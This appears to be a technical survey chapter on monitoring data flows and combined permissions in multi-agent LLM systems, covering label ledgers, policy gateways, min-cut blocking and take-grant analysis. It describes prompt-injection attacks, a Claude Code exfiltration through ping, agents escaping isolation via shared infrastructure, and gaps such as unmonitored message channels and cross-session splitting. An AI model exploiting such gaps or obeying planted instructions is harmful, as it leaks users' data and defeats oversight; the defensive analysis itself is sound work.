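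Agents are marked only for whether they come from a verified source, while databases are marked for vetting and personal data. In the experiments, a language model proposed the tools' attributes and people corrected them. On 80 tools, the model and the human annotators had an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement). They agreed less about sensitivity, at 0.77. For instance, the model rated the sensitivity of a tool that opens web pages as low, but the annotators rated it as moderate because the tool could lead users to phishing sites.

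A policy rule in SEAgent has a path pattern, a condition on the attributes along the path, and an action (allow, deny or ask the user). One rule denies a call to the email tool if a path leads to it from a highly sensitive tool that returns personal data. This rule checks the flow from source to sink, but it covers only the email tool, so Calendar's invitations would need a separate rule. SEAgent checks more specific rules first, applies the first one that matches, and allows any call that matches none. When the action is to ask, the user sees the path and can refuse the call, allow it once, or always allow that pattern. Always allowing a pattern creates a permanent exception, which in effect declassifies every later flow of the same kind.

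In single-agent tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. The single-agent tests also included a set of ordinary tasks, on which SEAgent raised two false alarms. Both were in tasks that needed three or more tools, for a false-alarm rate of 5.13% in that group. In both, an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest marking Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms but also let through malicious instructions planted in an article.

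There is much less evidence for several agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark, so they used a case study. A search agent from an unverified source told a smart-lock agent to unlock the front door, and SEAgent blocked the call because a route led from the unverified agent to the lock. They also ran teams of nine and five agents on travel and mortgage tasks, but switched off policy enforcement because a language model simulated the tools and there was nothing real to label. Those runs measured speed and task success, not detection or false-positive rates.

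In the company, SEAgent would have trouble with the notes file because files aren't nodes in its graph, so Records' write and Report's read would appear as two unconnected tool calls. SEAgent could catch the leak only if somebody had marked the tool that reads notes as returning sensitive personal data, but then it would also stop harmless emails based on that file.

The published algorithm could also miss some indirect routes and block some harmless calls. It compares a rule only with paths of the same length. A rule with one unspecified node in the middle would therefore match a route through Report but miss one through Report and Outreach, although the paper's text suggests that such rules cover indirect routes in general. The graph also does not record times, so if Calendar sent an invitation and then read notes, the next check could find a route from notes to the earlier invitation and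 block a harmless call.

SEAgent clears both its graph and the agents' contexts after each round, which consists of one user request and everything the agents do to answer it. According to Ji and colleagues, if it kept both, a web search in one round could make an unrelated request for a photo in the next look like an attack. If it cleared only the graph, a web page could tell an agent to share the user's location next time, and the instruction would stay in the agent's context with no edge in the graph to show where it came from.

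SEAgent stores past requests and tool results, and a language model selects the ones the next request needs. The selected items return to the agent's context with edges from the user or tool that supplied them, but anything further upstream is lost. If Records wrote notes to a file on Monday and Report read them on Tuesday in answer to a new request, Tuesday's graph would contain the reading tool and Report but not Records or the customer database, even though the file survives the reset.

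### Carrying the label through a file

ActiveSecHarness handles the notes file better because it keeps a ledger of file labels. Suppose agent A reads something sensitive and then writes a file, and agent B reads that file and then tries to use the network. Hegelich and colleagues state a proposition that the system's monitor will refuse B's call unless somebody with authority has redacted or declassified the file. The proposition assumes that every transfer goes through a channel the monitor checks.

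The proof sketch tracks the label. Here, ℓ(A) is the label of agent A, ℓ(f) is the label of file f, and ⊔ is the least upper bound.

1. When A writes f, the ledger sets ℓ(f) to ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(A). Since A is sensitive, f becomes sensitive.
2. When B reads f, the ledger sets ℓ(B) to ℓ(B) ⊔ ℓ(f), so B becomes sensitive.
3. The monitor refuses network access to any sensitive agent, so it refuses B's call.

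In one of the 12 attacks tested, the first agent read a secret and wrote an encoded version to notes.txt, and the second read the file and posted its contents to an approved web address. Even an ideal policy that examined each call separately let the attack through, because every step was within the agents' permitted scope, but the ledger blocked it. The test used prepared tool calls rather than live agents.

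The argument is sound if its conditions hold, and the most doubtful is that the monitor checks every channel, which security engineers call complete mediation. In the company, this condition could hold for the route through Calendar, which consists of a file write, a file read and an external invitation. The route through Outreach is less certain, because Report passes the data on in a message. The definition behind the proposition has rules for writing and reading files but none for direct messages between agents. If the framework passes the message in memory, Outreach's label stays empty and the email goes out. Adding a rule that sets ℓ(B) to ℓ(B) ⊔ ℓ(A) when A messages B would close this gap.

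Other gaps are harder to anticipate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and ping an address that contained them, and looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server. A monitor could examine every ping and still miss this leak if its policy listed ping as harmless, so the policy also has to identify which calls can carry data out.

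Agents may also find channels that nobody meant to provide. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, according to the same paper, the agents got around their isolation through shared infrastructure. Denning's model leaves out channels in which one program signals to another by changing how busy the computer is. A proof about files can't rule out such channels, so a company that relies on the proposition has to check the condition for its own system, and again whenever it adds a tool.

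### Alerting and blocking

The same label test can run before or after an event. If it runs on the log at 09:10, the company learns that customers' phone numbers went to a supplier four minutes earlier. The company can ask the supplier to delete them and can stop the next email, but it can't recall the one already sent. If the test runs inside the mail tool at 09:06, it blocks the email before it is sent.

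When deciding whether to block an action, the monitor can use only the information that has already arrived. Suppose the record of Report's message takes two minutes to arrive from another machine. At 09:06 the monitor would still have no label for Outreach and would allow the email, while a check at 09:10 would find the whole path. It therefore makes sense to check both before the email is sent and afterwards. To block reliably, the monitor has to control the transfers, so that a label arrives with the data.

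Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the checks usually take far less time than a language model needs to write a reply. Updating the ledger in ActiveSecHarness took about 24 microseconds per step in tasks of 50 steps, and all its checks together took a median of 0.27 milliseconds. SEAgent's policy checks averaged between 3 and 6 milliseconds.

A false block does more harm than a false alert, because it can keep an invoice from a customer, while a false alert only takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. A company might reasonably block messages when the data is very sensitive and the recipient is unknown, hold doubtful ones for a person to approve, and only log the rest. If it holds too many, the person will start approving them without reading.

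### Choosing which transfers to stop

The sink isn't the only place to block. Stopping any transfer along a route breaks that route, and some transfers matter much less to the business than others. Suppose the company estimates how many hours of extra work a week each stoppage would cause:

| Transfer to stop | Hours of extra work a week |
|---|---|
| customer database → Records | 20 |
| Records → notes | 7 |
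| notes → Report | 8 |
| Report → Outreach | 3 |
| Outreach → outside | 12 |
| notes → Calendar | 1 |
| Calendar → outside | 6 |

A cut is a set of transfers whose removal leaves no route from the source to the outside. A minimum cut is one with the smallest total weight, measured here in hours. Blocking both sinks has a weight of 12 + 6 = 18 hours, and keeping Records from writing to notes has a weight of 7. The minimum cut consists of Report's messages to Outreach and Calendar's reads of notes, with a weight of 3 + 1 = 4 hours.

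No cut can have a total weight below 4. The two routes share their first two transfers and separate at notes, so any cut must include either a shared transfer, which has a weight of at least 7, or at least one transfer on each branch, which adds at least 3 on the Report branch and 1 on the Calendar branch.

For larger graphs, a program can use the max-flow min-cut theorem. It treats each cost as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most water that could flow from the source to the outside. This maximum always equals the cost of the lowest-cost cut. Here 3 units can flow through Outreach and 1 through Calendar, again giving 4. If there are several sources, the program adds an artificial starting point and connects it to all of them with pipes of unlimited capacity. It can join several sinks to an artificial endpoint in the same way. Standard algorithms solve the problem in polynomial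 time.

A company planning ahead should ignore the times in the log for this calculation and include every transfer its agents can make, in any order. That morning, only the route through Outreach leaked, so stopping Report's messages, at 3 hours, would have been enough. But Calendar now holds customer data and could send its next invitation at any time.

The cut also blocks legitimate traffic. If suppliers need the quarterly totals, the company can send them through the redaction program and leave that approved route out of the calculation. The best cut depends on the estimates. If the estimate for stopping Report's messages were 9 hours instead of 3, the best cut would be to keep Records from writing to notes.

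## When do combined permissions exceed what one agent should hold?

Unlike the path check, the permission check works from the agents' settings alone. It starts with a group's combined permissions, meaning all the permissions that at least one member holds. If P(a) is the set of permissions that agent a holds, the combined permissions of agents a₁ to aₙ are the union

P(a₁) ∪ P(a₂) ∪ … ∪ P(aₙ)

A group's permissions are excessive when their union contains a forbidden combination that no member holds alone. Ordinary reviews of single agents already cover combinations that one member holds. If Outreach could read the customer database itself, for example, a reviewer would find the problem without looking at any other agent.

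In the four-agent company, the forbidden combination is {read customer records, send external email}. Here is the result for some of the possible groups:

| Group | Can read customer records | Can send external email | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, Report | yes | no | no |
| Records, Outreach | yes | yes | yes |
| Records, Calendar | yes | no | no |
| Report, Outreach, Calendar | no | yes | no |
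| Records, Report, Outreach | yes | yes | yes |

Counting single agents, there are 15 possible groups, and the four that include both Records and Outreach fail. Records and Calendar together pass, even though Calendar could send the same data outside in an invitation. The company could add {read customer records, send external invitations} to its list, and then six groups would fail. Forbidding the combination of reading customer records and any outbound operation would be safer, because the next tool somebody installs may send data out in a third way.

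Adding an agent to a group can't remove a forbidden combination of permissions. So if the combined permissions of all the company's agents contain no forbidden combination, no smaller group has one either, and the reviewer can stop there.

### Permissions that lead to other permissions

An agent's settings rarely list everything it can do, because it may be able to use one permission to get another. Suppose the company later lets Records read a configuration folder that contains the mail server's password, and lets Report run scripts. Two rules describe what follows:

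1. An agent or group that can read the configuration folder can get the mail password.
2. An agent or group that has the mail password and can run scripts can send external email.

The Records agent can get the password, and the Report agent can run a script that uses it to send external email. Neither can do this alone, because Records can't run scripts and Report doesn't have the password. Their combined permissions are therefore excessive, even though the plain union of their settings doesn't include an email tool.

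The closure of a set of permissions is everything its holders can obtain by applying such rules until nothing new appears. A reviewer needs to take the union of the agents' permissions before computing the closure. If the reviewer computes each agent's closure separately and then merges the results, the merged set contains the password and the right to run scripts, but not the right to send email.

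*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives an efficient way to compute closures. Each rule has a counter of its missing inputs. When the group gains a permission, the program lowers the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the program adds that rule's outputs to the group's permissions. With n permissions and m rules, each needing at most k inputs, the running time is on the order of n + mk.

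Spera's central theorem is that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden result alone, may be able to reach it together. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. The proof is a single rule with two inputs and a forbidden output, where each agent holds one input. If every rule had only one input, any forbidden result that the pair could reach would also be within reach of one agent alone. The company can write a forbidden pair in the same form, as a rule whose two inputs produce the forbidden result "leak".

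Rules with several inputs seem to be common in ordinary tool use. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 tool-use traces from two benchmarks, but these were everyday dependencies, not dangerous ones.

### The coalition criterion

A set of permissions is unsafe if its closure contains a forbidden result. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one permission makes it safe. Under Spera's coalition criterion, a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its combined permissions contain a minimal unsafe set.

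The proof relies on the fact that extra permissions never shrink a closure. If the group's union contains a minimal unsafe set, the group can reach everything that set can reach, including the forbidden result. Conversely, if the union is unsafe, we can go through its permissions one at a time and discard each one whose removal leaves the remaining set unsafe. The final set is still unsafe, but removing any of its permissions would make it safe, so it is a minimal unsafe set contained in the union.

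In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) apply the same principle to users with different levels of access to one model. They judge a group of users who pool their outputs by its members' combined access.

Spera proposes to compute the list of all minimal unsafe sets once, in advance, and to check each new group against it. This works well if the list is short, but it can become very long. No set on the list can contain another, so the list is longest when it consists of every set containing half of the permissions. For 12 permissions, that is 924 sets of six.

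The list of minimal unsafe sets can also be very long when there are few rules. Suppose a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients, and each has its own two permissions, either of which can supply it. Every way of choosing one permission per ingredient gives a minimal unsafe set, so 40 permissions and 41 rules produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets.

Spera instead attributes the difficulty to checking a single set, claiming that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given set belongs on the list. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample can be verified quickly, but no known method quickly rules out counterexamples in every case. The claim conflicts with Spera's own definition, under which a program can test a set of six permissions by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure after removing each permission in turn. That takes seven runs of a fast algorithm. Each entry is therefore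 easy to check, and the difficulty comes from the number of entries.

A company can check a group of agents without the list by computing the closure of the union of their permissions once and looking for a forbidden result. If it finds one, the discarding procedure from the proof takes at most one more closure run per permission to identify a minimal unsafe set, which shows the company which permissions to separate.

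### Billing and payment agents at a telecom company

Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, applies the method to customer service at a telecom company. The model has 12 capabilities, which here play the part of permissions, and six rules. Two capabilities are forbidden: changing a customer's payment details and exporting account data in bulk. There are three agents:

| Agent | Capabilities |
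|---|---|
| Billing | classify requests, look up customers, read billing history, log disputes, check eligibility for credits |
| Service | classify requests, look up customers, query service plans, check eligibility for plans |
| Payment | classify requests, look up customers, read payment data |

Under one rule, anyone who can read both billing history and payment data counts as able to export account data in bulk. This is a policy judgement, since the two read permissions don't by themselves allow an export. The billing agent can read billing history and the payment agent can read payment data, so together they count as able to perform the bulk export, which is forbidden.

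Spera writes that this group is unsafe even though every agent and every pair is safe. This can't be correct, because the billing and payment agents are an unsafe pair. Checking every pair would have caught them if the check computed the closure of each pair's union.

The claim about individual agents also fails under the published rules. Any agent that can classify requests can read billing history, and any that can also look up customers can read payment data. All three agents can classify requests and look up customers, so each can read both kinds of data and reach the bulk export alone. Spera's trace of a sample session contains the same mistake, since its second step lists billing history and payment data as reachable but marks the session as safe.

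The published list of minimal unsafe sets is therefore incomplete. It has two entries, one for changing payment details and one for reading billing history together with payment data. The definition requires three more:

- exporting account data in bulk, which is forbidden by itself;
- classifying requests and reading payment data;
- classifying requests and looking up customers.

The example works as intended if somebody has to grant the rights to read billing history and payment data, so that agents can't get either right through the other rules. Each of the three agents then passes alone, and the billing and payment agents are the only pair that fails. If a published model with six rules can contain errors like these, a company with several hundred rules should expect some too. It could catch many of them by running the closure on each agent separately before checking groups.

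### Separation of duty

Banks and armies have long dealt with a version of this problem by requiring several people for a sensitive task. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines the rule precisely. A policy names n permissions and a number k, and no group of fewer than k users may together hold all n.

Their example is buying goods, which takes four permissions: placing an order, checking the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. The company has two policies. Completing all four steps must take at least three people, and ordering and paying must take at least two. The permissions are as follows:

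| Person | Order | Invoice | Delivery | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | | | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | yes | | |
| Carl | yes | | | |

Nobody can both order and pay, so the company satisfies the policy on those two steps. But Alice and Bob together hold all four permissions, which violates the requirement for three people. Moving the payment permission from Alice to Carl would be worse, because Carl could then both order goods and pay for them. Giving it to a fourth person, Dana, would meet both requirements. Completing the task would then need Alice for the delivery, Bob for the invoice and Dana for the payment.

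The four agents satisfy a rule of this kind too. A company that requires at least two actors to read customer records and send external email would pass, because Records and Outreach count as two. But a second actor adds protection only if it would notice something wrong and refuse. As Li and colleagues recount, the computer scientist Roger Needham observed in 1973 that with two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. With agents, one deception may be enough, because an instruction planted in a customer's complaint can travel from Records through notes and Report to Outreach, and each agent may follow it.

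An influence graph shows which agents can affect one another. It makes more sense to count a group of such agents as one actor than to count each agent separately. Records, Report and Outreach then count as one actor that holds both permissions, so the company fails the separation-of-duty test. With k = 2 and groups in place of users, that test amounts to the permission check.

### How hard separation of duty is to verify

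Li and colleagues prove that checking whether a company satisfies such policies is coNP-complete. The check is hard because it must determine whether any k − 1 users together hold all n permissions, which is the well-known hard problem of set cover.

Many companies enforce separation of duty indirectly, by declaring that nobody may hold certain roles together. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "warehouse" or "finance". Checking whether everybody obeys these declarations is easy, but Li and colleagues show that verifying that the declarations enforce separation of duty is again coNP-complete. This holds even in the simplest case, where the declarations exclude pairs of roles and the policy only forbids any single user from holding all n permissions. Exclusions between roles cannot enforce this policy if one role contains all n permissions.

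These results describe the worst case, and most fleets of agents are far from it. The simplest direct check of a policy tries every group of k − 1 actors. For k = 2, that means checking each actor once. With 200 agents, k = 3 requires checking 19,900 pairs and k = 4 requires checking about 1.3 million groups of three, which an ordinary computer can handle. At k = 10 there are more than a quadrillion groups, but few companies would want a rule that requires ten independent agents for one task. Li and colleagues also note that the direct check's running time grows exponentially only in k.

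Verifying role exclusions can be difficult even at k = 2. Li and colleagues translate the problem into a form accepted by standard logic solvers, which handle most such problems efficiently in practice. It also helps that the size of the problem depends on the number of roles, which is usually much smaller than the number of users. One European bank had about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles.

Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that a related safety problem in a newer model, next-generation access control, is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm was much faster than brute force under realistic assumptions, but it came close to its worst case on real-world examples of mutually exclusive attributes. A company with a few dozen agents can avoid most of this difficulty by checking the agents' actual permissions instead of relying on role exclusions.

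### When permissions change during a task

A check of current permissions can miss a violation that takes place in stages. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order while he has permission to place orders. An administrator then revokes that permission and gives him permission to authorise payments. Bob authorises payment for his own order, though he never held both permissions at once.

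Agents that join and leave a session create the same problem. Spera's telecom model requires a new check when an agent joins but not when one leaves, because the remaining agents can't reach more with fewer permissions. But data that an agent copied can remain after it leaves. Suppose the billing agent copies billing history into a shared file and leaves, and the payment agent then joins. The current permissions no longer include reading billing history in the company's database, so the check against Spera's list would let the payment agent in. The payment agent could then read the billing history in the file alongside its own payment data.

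*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a tool gateway that checks each proposed action against a history of everything already done in the session. The history covers the whole chain of agents working on a user's request, and agents can't edit it. When one agent delegates work to another, the second can receive only permissions that the first has, and it inherits every restriction on the first.

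The gateway sorts tool calls into action types, such as "read" or "send external". A company then writes two kinds of restriction. A forbidden pair means two action types may not both occur in one session, in either order. A forbidden sequence means a series of action types may not occur in a certain order, even with other actions in between. One such sequence is "read", then "write", then "send internally", which can move data in small steps that the pair rules don't catch.

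In the company, the user's request at 09:00 might start one session for all four agents. If the forbidden pair is reading customer records and sending anything outside the company, the gateway would block Outreach's email at 09:06. It would also block Calendar's harmless invitation at 09:02, because Records had read the database two minutes earlier. The path check allows that invitation, but Muruaga's gateway doesn't track where data went, so it in effect applies a single label to the whole session.

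### What Muruaga's tests found

Muruaga first ran the gateway on prepared cases from two benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB). The question in each case was whether the gateway would block the attacker's tool call, given the earlier actions. The percentages show how many attacks got through:

| Attack type | No gateway | Complete list | Incomplete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data stealing (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
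| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| ASB, stealthy (200 cases) | 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| ASB, disruptive (200 cases) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the remaining direct harm came from a single permitted action with harmful content, which a rule about combinations can't catch. The stealthy attacks that got through the complete list used two data-export tools that the test had classified as "write". If it had classified them as "send external", an existing rule would have blocked both.

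Muruaga also tested live agents on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if an attacker had taken over the model. Attacks that sent data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway, depending on the attack and the setting, and never succeeded with it. Across all kinds of attack, 18 of 609 got past the gateway. Fourteen of these used the same type of action as the user's real task, and the other four deleted files after reading, a pair nobody had put on the list.

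The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. Over 949 runs, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved them. These figures cover all of the gateway's checks, including one that compares actions with the user's stated task, so they don't measure the effect of the forbidden pairs alone.

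There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to groups of agents. First, InjecAgent and AgentDojo test one agent at a time, and the evidence on chains of agents comes from 99 scenarios that Muruaga designed, all of which gave the expected result. Second, Muruaga wrote separate restrictions for each benchmark setting, so the tests show that the gateway enforces well-chosen restrictions, but not how likely a company is to write such restrictions for its own agents.

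### What the guarantee assumes

Muruaga proves that no sequence of approved actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that every such outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the forbidden list. This holds because the gateway refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair with an action already in the session's history.

The proof needs a complete list. In the InjecAgent test, omitting just one pair let data-stealing attacks through. Muruaga suggests starting from the outcomes a company wants to prevent and counting how many of them the restrictions cover. In AgentDojo's workspace setting, seven pairs and eight sequences gave full coverage. But this measure leaves out any outcome that nobody foresaw.

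The gateway can also drop a pair from the list for a session if the user's request explicitly authorises both actions. A request to email a customer her invoice might need such an exception, but a planted instruction in the same session could then exploit it.

The proof also requires serialised checks, which means the gateway finishes one request before it starts the next. Suppose Records asks to read the customer database just as Outreach asks to send an email. If two copies of the gateway check the history at once, neither finds the other's action there, so both approve and the forbidden pair occurs. To prevent this, the gateway has to lock the history from when it starts checking a request until it has recorded the decision. The wait should be short on one machine, where the full check took a median of about 0.05 milliseconds. Agents spread over several machines would all have to use the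 same locked history, and Muruaga didn't measure how long that takes.

Even with a complete list and serialised checks, the guarantee covers only one session. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants against the gateway, which blocked 23. The other variant read data in one session and sent it in another. The design allows this because each session starts with an empty history. In the company, Records could fill notes in a morning session and Outreach could email the contents that afternoon. Li and colleagues make the same objection to rules that only stop a user from using two mutually exclusive roles in one session, since the user can finish the task in the next session.

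### Ten readers and eight senders

A check of combined permissions doesn't depend on sessions, but it raises a lot of alerts. In a larger company with 10 agents that can only read sensitive data and 8 that can only send things outside, every reader combined with any sender holds a forbidden pair of permissions. The check therefore flags 10 × 8 = 80 of the 153 possible pairs of agents, or just over half. If the company checks groups of every size, it flags (2¹⁰ − 1) × (2⁸ − 1) = 260,865 of the 262,143 possible groups, or 99.5%.

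The check would flag the same 80 pairs whether all 18 agents shared one folder or each ran on a separate machine with no connection to the others. If only three of those pairs could pass data or instructions between them, the other 77 alerts would be false, for a precision of 3.75%. Because each reader conflicts with all eight senders, the company could clear all the alerts only by removing every reader or every sender. To get a usable number of alerts, it needs to know which agents can affect one another, which a list of permissions alone doesn't show.

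## Which agents can combine their permissions?

Two agents can combine their permissions only if data can pass between them. Suppose Records can read the customer database and Outreach can send email, a forbidden combination. If nothing Records writes can reach Outreach, the two agents cannot use those permissions together.

Before running any agents, a company can use its settings to estimate which agents can affect which others. The result is an influence graph with one node for each agent. An arrow goes from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or can send the second messages. The four-agent company has three arrows: Records → Report and Records → Calendar, both through the notes file, and Report → Outreach, through messages.

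Following the arrows in the data-flow graph removes many alerts. If the company forbids any group to both read customer records and send anything outside, 6 of its 15 possible groups break the rule. Only two of these matter: Records with Calendar, and Records with Report and Outreach. Records and Outreach can't leak by themselves, because they need Report to carry the data between them. The other three groups just add agents to a group that can already leak.

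Unlike a graph of observed transfers, an influence graph includes arrows that no data may ever cross.

### The take-grant model

In the 1970s, computer scientists were asking how many actors must cooperate to pass on a right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had shown that, in a very general model of access rights, no algorithm can always decide whether somebody will eventually obtain a given right. In the simpler take-grant model, algorithms can decide this in time proportional to the size of the graph.

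Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes a graph of subjects, which can act (such as users and programs), and objects, which can't (such as files). Each edge lists the rights that one node has over another. Two of these rights can move other rights around:

- If x has the "take" right over y, x can copy to itself any right that y holds.
- If x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y a copy of any right that x holds.

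Subjects can also create new nodes and remove rights. Objects can hold rights too, much as a folder can hold a password.

Suppose Records holds a key to the customer database and can put things into a folder, and Outreach can take things out of that folder. Records grants the folder its right to the database by leaving a copy of the key there. Outreach takes the key and can now read the database. This transfer needs two conspirators because both agents had to act. If somebody had already left the key in the folder, Outreach could have taken it alone.

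Snyder calls it theft when an actor obtains a right without any of the right's original owners granting it. An owner can still take part in other ways, because somebody might trick it into helping. This matters for language-model agents, which are easy to trick.

Now replace the folder with a Courier agent, and suppose Records and Outreach can hand things to Courier but can't take anything from it. Outreach can still get the key:

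1. Outreach creates a new folder and gives Courier the right to put things in it.
2. Records gives Courier the key.
3. Courier puts the key in the new folder.
4. Outreach takes it out.

This needs three conspirators. It also shows that if every subject cooperates, a chain of take and grant rights between them can carry other rights both ways, whichever way the take and grant rights point.

Snyder gives a general method for finding the smallest number of conspirators. Each subject has an access set, which contains the subject itself, every node it can reach through a chain of take rights, and every node it can grant to at the end of such a chain. Two subjects are neighbours if their access sets share a node that is either one of the two subjects or a place where one can leave a right for the other to pick up. Snyder proves that the minimum is the number of subjects on the shortest path between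 the recipient's end and the owner's end.

In the company's actual leak, however, Outreach only receives a copy of some of the database's contents and never obtains the right to read the database. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) calls this a de facto transfer. In a de jure transfer, the recipient gains the right itself. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) works out how many actors are necessary and sufficient to share information, and uses the result to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft on a network. In the company, sending customer data out takes two agents through Calendar and three through Outreach.

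### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs, the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that lets an attacker do harm, even though each tool is harmless alone. In one attack, somebody posted an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub that contained hidden instructions. An agent that read the issue then leaked data from a repository it could access.

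An agent can call its tools in almost any combination, so testing a few expected sequences isn't enough. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes an analysis that first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools. Labels on the graph show how far to trust each tool, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. The analysis then looks for sequences that would break security and scores each one. The settings are enough to build a graph, and data from running agents can add to it.

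Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists two kinds of toxic flow:

- A data leak needs tools that together supply Willison's lethal trifecta: untrusted content, private data and a way to send information to an attacker.
- A destructive flow needs a tool that returns untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money.

One tool can fill several roles. The company's database tool exposes private data and, through the complaints field, also returns untrusted content.

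The current scanner, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, finds the agents installed on a computer and reads their configuration files. It then connects to their tool servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect agents to tools), and retrieves the tools' names and descriptions. It sends these to Snyk's service for analysis and reports toxic flows along with other problems, such as instructions hidden in a tool's description. It doesn't store the contents of the agents' tool calls. To get the descriptions, the scanner has to start any local tool servers by running the commands in the configuration files, so Snyk recommends scanning untrusted configurations inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

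The method was designed for the tools of one agent system. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* describes the ingredients of a leak as appearing together "inside a single agent execution". If the company analysed its agents one by one, Records, Report and Outreach would each lack part of the trifecta, so the method would not report a data leak. If the company instead treated all the tools as belonging to one agent, it would get an alert even if no shared file connected Records to another agent.

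Neither Meta's Rule of Two nor the definition of a data leak covers a careless summary of trusted records. The consultancy Thoughtworks rated toxic flow analysis "Assess" in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), describing it as promising but at an early stage.

### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) builds a graph between agents. The term "least autonomy" extends "least privilege", the old rule that each user or program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Parisel considers what an agent can do together with the agents it can influence.

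The theory starts by arranging the company's resources in a tree, like folders inside folders, with the whole company at the top. The distance between two actions a and b depends on where their resources are in the tree:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2, set by the more sensitive of the two resources. Each extra level of depth divides the distance by 4, while F at most doubles it, so a difference in sensitivity never outweighs a difference in depth. Two actions on the same resource have distance 0.

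The graph then follows from four definitions:

- **Meeting.** Agents U and V meet if U can write a resource that V can read, or if the two can exchange messages. A meeting through a resource has a direction. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because a reply to a task can carry instructions back.
- **Influence potential.** If U and V meet through a resource, the potential from U to V is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. If they meet through messages, it is the largest distance between any action of U and any action of V. If both apply, the larger number counts.
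- **Arrow.** The graph has an arrow from U to V if they meet and the potential is at least a threshold, θ, which the company chooses.
- **Effective autonomy.** U's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

A "collusion predicate" then tests pairs of agents. In spite of its name, it requires no evidence of intent. It holds for U and V in any of three situations:

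- **Authorisation composition.** U can approve something that gives V access to a resource, and U can influence V.
- **Decision manipulation.** U can approve something that gives V access to a resource, and V can influence U.
- **Cross-domain exposure.** U can influence V, and policy says to keep two parts of the company separate, but U's effective autonomy extends into one part and V's into the other.

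Here "influence" includes indirect influence through other agents. A system satisfies least autonomy if no pair meets the predicate, the company has explicitly allowed every arrow, and no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions farther apart than a set limit.

### The finance and engineering case

Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company whose Operations division contains Finance and Engineering. One agent can write to the wire-transfer system in Finance and to a queue of signing authorisations. Another can read the release manifest in Engineering and that same queue, which links the two agents.

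The largest distance between what the first agent can write and what the other can read is the distance from wire transfers to the release manifest. The smallest part of the company that contains both is Operations, which has depth 1, so the tree contributes 2^−3, or 1/8. Both resources have a multiplier of 1.75. The influence potential is therefore

1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875

Parisel set the threshold to exactly this number to mark the boundary between Finance and Engineering, so the graph gets an arrow. The company's policy also allows anyone with authority over the queue to release the manifest. The pair therefore meets the predicate through authorisation composition.

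In one passage of the paper, a potential is high-impact only if it is greater than the threshold, but the definition of an arrow uses "at least". Under "greater than", this arrow and two others would disappear, along with both cases of collusion in the example. The published algorithm also uses "at least", so that is presumably the intended rule.

The example's case of decision manipulation shows a more serious problem. One agent requests a release and writes the evidence for it, and another reads that evidence and decides, so the requester can influence a decision about its own access. But the potential reaches 0.21875 only because the deciding agent can also read a deployment policy in Engineering, which is not part of how the requester influences the decision.

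If the company stops the deciding agent from reading the deployment policy, the largest distance falls to 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, and the arrow disappears. The predicate then no longer holds for the pair, even though the requester still writes the evidence and the deciding agent still relies on it.

### The theory applied to the four agents

Parisel's graph also misses the leak in the four-agent company at any threshold above zero. Records can write only to notes, and Calendar can read only notes. The distance from notes to itself is 0, so there is no arrow from Records to Calendar or, for the same reason, from Records to Report. Report and Outreach may get arrows in both directions because they exchange messages, but Records remains unconnected, so its access to the customer database is not combined with the other agents' permissions.

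For a shared file, the potential depends on what the first agent can write and what the second can read, but the harm a leak can do depends on what the first can read and what the second can send. If Records and Calendar exchanged messages instead of sharing a file, the potential would include the distance from the customer database to external invitations, which is probably one of the largest in the company. The same transfer would then count as much more serious under the theory.

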